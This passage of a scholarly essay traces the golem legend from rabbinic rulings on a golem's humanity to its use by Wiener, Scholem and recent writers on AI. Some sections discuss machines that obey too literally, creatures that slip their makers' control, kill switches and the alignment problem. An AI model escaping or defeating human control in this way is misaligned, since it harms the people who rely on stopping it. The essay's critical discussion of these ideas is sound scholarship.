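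Rosenfeld considered three possible requirements for being human: human parents, human form and intelligence. He relied mostly on whether the rabbis treated killing a creature as murder. Eleazar Fleckeles, a rabbi in Prague around 1800, ruled that it would be murder to let a severely deformed newborn die. Later authorities also rejected a seventeenth-century doubt about whether a person without intelligence was fully human in law. So a child of human parents is human whatever its form or intelligence. That left open whether something without human parents could be human, and the closest precedent was the golem.

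According to Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025), Zevi Ashkenazi brought the golem into Jewish law in 1712 by asking whether one could count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer. Ashkenazi, known as the Hakham Tsevi, was Jacob Emden's father and a descendant of Elijah of Chełm. The Talmud treats a person who adopts a child as its parent, so a righteous man's golem might count as his child and therefore as a Jew. But Rabbi Zera returned the man Rava had created to dust, and nobody called Zera a murderer. Ashkenazi ruled that a golem does not count.

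Modern writers disagree about Ashkenazi's grounds. Yosie Levine, his biographer, thinks he meant that no artificial creature is human unless it comes from a human womb. Rosenfeld thinks Ashkenazi mentioned the womb only to argue that the death penalty for murder might not apply to killing someone who never grew inside a mother. The verse in Genesis that sets the penalty can be read as referring to "a man within a man". Ashkenazi's responsum (written answer) fits Rosenfeld's reading better. In it, he argues that even if destroying Rava's man was not murder, Zera would not have done it if the man could have completed a quorum. Still, a being that people may destroy without committing murder is hardly a full human being, so Levine's summary isn't far off.

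Rosenfeld then looked at the rabbis who commented on the ruling. They all agreed that Rava's man was not human and looked for further reasons. Nearly all said he lacked intelligence, and none said he lacked human parents. Emden compared him to a dog trained to run errands and called him an animal in human shape. Rosenfeld concluded that a golem able to talk with Zera "might well have been regarded as human."

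This is an argument from silence, which Rosenfeld had called less than convincing a few pages earlier, when he discussed whether the Talmud would have mentioned human-like sea creatures. Emden argues that children don't count towards the quorum although they are human and Jewish, so a golem without any intelligence certainly doesn't. That makes intelligence necessary for being counted, but Rosenfeld also needs it to be sufficient. Gershon Hanokh Leiner, a late nineteenth-century rabbi whom Rosenfeld doesn't cite, supports him better. Leiner held that a flawless maker could have created a complete human being, and he pointed out that Adam had no mother either.

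Rosenfeld advised waiting to see whether research could produce an intelligent golem. He denied that the research was sinful in itself, and ended, "Let us build our golems in the sight of God." Wiener had also thought it legitimate to build automata, but he worried about the builders' motives. Rosenfeld was content that in the West these motives were usually not anti-religious.

The ruling on whether a golem can count toward a prayer quorum is now a standard starting point for Jewish discussions of artificial intelligence. *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (The Jewish Link, 2025) complains that much of this discussion goes no further, and concedes that the analogy may seem strained because a golem is a physical body and AI is code. The complaint is fair, because the ruling concerns only the golem's status and doesn't help with badly stated goals or owners who blame their machines.

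An essay in Sapir (2023) finds a lesson about control in the family's story. It argues that making a golem requires the divine name, which nobody can control, so every golem has the potential for disaster. It cites Elijah's scarred face as evidence. But Rava's man goes where Rava sends him and returns to dust when Zera tells him to, so the argument fits the Chełm legend but not golems in general.

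### Control and will in Wiener's golem

Scholars often give the golem a larger role in Wiener's book than he did. Vudka reports that Wiener warned that learning machines could overcome their makers, and adds that for Wiener "such a machine" is the modern counterpart of the golem. Wiener made these points separately, and his sentence about the counterpart refers to machines in general and explains his title. Vudka also describes the golem of myth as a man-made machine that "gains a mind of its own", which a reader could easily take as a description of Wiener's golem too. Wiener's golem never acts, and he denied that a machine's danger came from an independent will.

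Vudka compares the myth with a 2015 open letter in which AI experts wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That demand is much closer to Wiener. A system can fail to do what people want without wanting anything itself, like the bottle factory in Wiener's example, which bankrupted its owner by making too many bottles.

Vudka describes a chain of creations that go wrong. In the Kabbalah of Isaac Luria, a sixteenth-century mystic, the vessels that held the divine light shattered, and the world came from the fragments. Adam then disobeyed God, the golem escaped its maker, and AI may be next. Wiener also connects God, man and machine, and he allows that a limited creator might lose to his creature. But he doesn't treat breakdown as the way new life begins, so his book supports the order of the chain but not Vudka's interpretation of it. Vudka's practical reason for studying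 the legend, that old stories influence how people design and regulate AI, is easier to defend.

In *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, Ambrus contrasts the golem with Frankenstein's monster, who reasons, suffers and rebels like a person. The golem has no plans of its own but can still get out of control, so Ambrus thinks it is a better image of Facebook. He finds the same tension in Wiener, whose machines are dangerous even though they obey completely.

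Ambrus acknowledges that Wiener mentions the golem only twice. He draws his evidence from the game between God and the Devil, the remark that a game-playing machine keeps turning itself into a different machine, and the passage about literal-minded magic. These passages support his account of Wiener's machines, but none of them mentions the golem, and the "cybernetic golem" is Ambrus's own idea.

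Ambrus applies this idea to Facebook's managers, who collect information about everyone and, he suggests, may forget to tell their device to leave them out. Every line of code they add to keep control also makes the system more capable and more tempting to use. Ambrus gives a better example earlier in the article, taken from Roger McNamee, an investor who became a critic of the company. Facebook's software aims to hold people's attention, and posts that provoke fear or anger spread faster than cheerful ones. The company asks for attention and gets outrage, as in the wishes Wiener warned about when he discussed "The Monkey's Paw".

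Ambrus is less accurate about Scholem. He says the main argument of the 1965 address is that computers may make God obsolete, as golem-making had threatened to do. Scholem mentioned the Ben Sira story and Nietzsche's "God is dead" only in passing, in an address that praises human creativity. Ambrus has since turned to the people who use the technology. According to the publisher's description of *From the Golem to Freedom*, Ambrus (2026) uses the golem to show how individuals live in a "totalitarian online environment", and looks for freedom in the experience of nothingness.

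### Kabbalah and software

Capeller (2017), in *The Golem Allegories*, criticizes Scholem's comparison of letters with binary digits. He says that the likeness between Kabbalah and software has become "a major cultural cliché" with only metaphorical value. His examples are Scholem's "enthusiastic assessments" of the Rehovot computer and Umberto Eco's novel *Foucault's Pendulum*, in which a character names his computer Abulafia, after the kabbalist.

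Capeller's charge is a little unfair to Scholem, who made the comparison in 1965, when it was fresh, and largely as a joke. But Scholem also claimed that a straight line ran from the kabbalists' golem to the engineers', and on that point Capeller is right, since by Scholem's own account the kabbalists' letters had a power that binary digits lack. Capeller doesn't think the comparison is worthless. He argues that whether the power of language seems real or metaphorical depends on what one thinks language is, and that people who repeat the cliché skip that question.

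Capeller then makes his own comparison between Goethe's enchanted broom and the golem that floods the house in Yudl Rosenberg's 1909 book. Both tales raise the question of what language can control an automatic machine. He follows them with Wiener's warning that a machine programmed for victory will deliver only victory, and correctly says that Wiener wrote this after discussing Goethe's poem. But he also calls Wiener's book a landmark in reading the golem as a moral warning about science. The book has that reputation, though Wiener hardly reads the golem that way in it.

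Apprich's *Errant Intelligence* (2026), a media theory of machine learning, accepts the comparison that Capeller distrusts. It disputes the idea of an autonomous AI, draws attention to the hidden labour behind it, and treats fallibility as central to machine intelligence. In the introduction, Apprich quotes Scholem's closing plea and writes that code brought both the mud golem and the silicon golem to life, and that in both "the symbolic bears the imprint of destruction."

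Scholem's plea shows that he connected the computer with destruction, but his address gives little support to a theory based on error, because he congratulated the computer's makers on a machine that seemed able to learn.

### Scholem's plea in the age of chatbots

Several recent writers on AI use Scholem's request that the golem and its creator develop peacefully and not destroy the world. The most ambitious is Michael Rosen, whose book *Like Silicon From Clay* came out in March 2025. In the extract in the Washington Examiner, he divides commentators on AI into four schools by whether they think the machines are independent of their makers and whether they welcome the machines. He looks to Jewish legend for a policy that takes something from each school.

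Rosen recommends that AI companies and industry bodies adopt and enforce strict voluntary guidelines, because he thinks many of the proposed regulations would "unduly shackle the golem". He also wants a kill switch in case of catastrophe, however unlikely. His general worry rests on Scholem's words about a creature that may outgrow its creator's control, but Scholem never discussed who should make the rules, so the preference for guidelines over laws is Rosen's own.

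The idea of a kill switch comes from the golem legend, but the legend is poor evidence that a kill switch is enough. In the version Scholem told, as Lilla retells it, Rabbi Loew had a way to stop the golem but forgot to use it, and frightened neighbours had to call him away from his prayers. One could as easily conclude that makers need other people to watch them, which would support outside regulation. Wiener also warned that an off switch is of little use to operators who don't know when to press it.

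In 2013 Charles Rubin, who wrote the essay in The New Atlantis, reviewed *Golems Among Us*, in which the rabbi Byron Sherwin uses the legend to judge cloning, genetic engineering and corporations. Rubin could not always tell whether Sherwin was drawing conclusions from the legend or reading it in the light of conclusions he already held. The same doubt applies to Rosen's preference for voluntary rules.

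Candace Kwiatek, a columnist for the *Dayton Jewish Observer*, begins her November 2025 column *What, if not golems?* with headlines about AI that diagnoses heart disease and AI that spreads hatred. She takes the Prague story as a warning about unchecked power and good intentions without foresight, which is a reasonable lesson to draw from a story about a rabbi's forgetfulness. She ends with Scholem's plea. The title comes from the novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer, who asked in 1984 what computers and robots were if not golems.

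Kwiatek found Scholem's plea in an article by Ro Oranim of the National Library of Israel, and her quotation leaves out "resign myself". Those words refer back to Scholem's joke about the institute of demonology he had failed to get. Without them the line reads like a solemn prophecy. Scholem meant the warning, but he gave it while joking that he had lost a competition with Pekeris.

She also misquotes Rubin. She attributes to him a warning that people must not imagine they can make something out of nothing, but in his essay he is summarising Sherwin's position, which he then questions. Sherwin calls human beings God's partners in creation, an idea Kwiatek also endorses. Rubin traces the phrase to a Talmudic passage which says that a judge who gives a completely true verdict, even once, is treated as if he had become God's partner. The passage praises good judgement and has no obvious connection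 with technology.

Rabbi Baroff's *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?*, written for the *Atlanta Jewish Times* about sixty years after Scholem's address, is the column most concerned with how AI fails. Baroff says that some golems took their orders too literally because they had no sense of context. He calls this an example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, including what they forget to say. He credits Scholem with foresight for naming the computer after such a creature.

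It was Wiener who foresaw the harm a machine could do by following orders literally, but neither Baroff nor Kwiatek mentions him. Rosen's extract names him only in Scholem's compliment, where Rosen calls him an engineer. Scholem's plea is easier to quote than Wiener's argument because it is short and names the golem, although Wiener explained much better how an obedient machine can do harm.

### Errors that recur

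Some mistakes appear in otherwise careful writing about the two texts.

| Claim | Where it appears | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scholem gave the address in 1969 | Lilla | The National Library of Israel dates it to 17 June 1965, and *Commentary* printed it in January 1966 |
| Golem Aleph was only the second computer in Israel | Washington Examiner | The Weizmann Institute alone had already used WEIZAC and an American CDC 1604 |
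| Scholem proposed the name weeks before the ceremony | Washington Examiner | A newspaper was already calling the machine a golem in December 1963 |
| "Aleph" refers to the first letter of *emet* | Apprich | It numbers the machine, and the institute called a later one GOLEM B |
| Wiener was the first to use the golem explicitly as an allegory of new technology | Ambrus | Čapek called the robot a modern golem in 1935, and Pauli used the golem for modern physics in 1954 |

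Rosen and Apprich both write that Scholem had in mind a golem who protected the Jews from attack, but Scholem's golem was a servant who did the rabbi's bidding and rested on the Sabbath. The error changes the story's lesson. A story about a protector who turns violent suggests that even a machine built for a noble purpose can become dangerous. In Scholem's story, the golem did ordinary work, and the trouble started because the rabbi was distracted.
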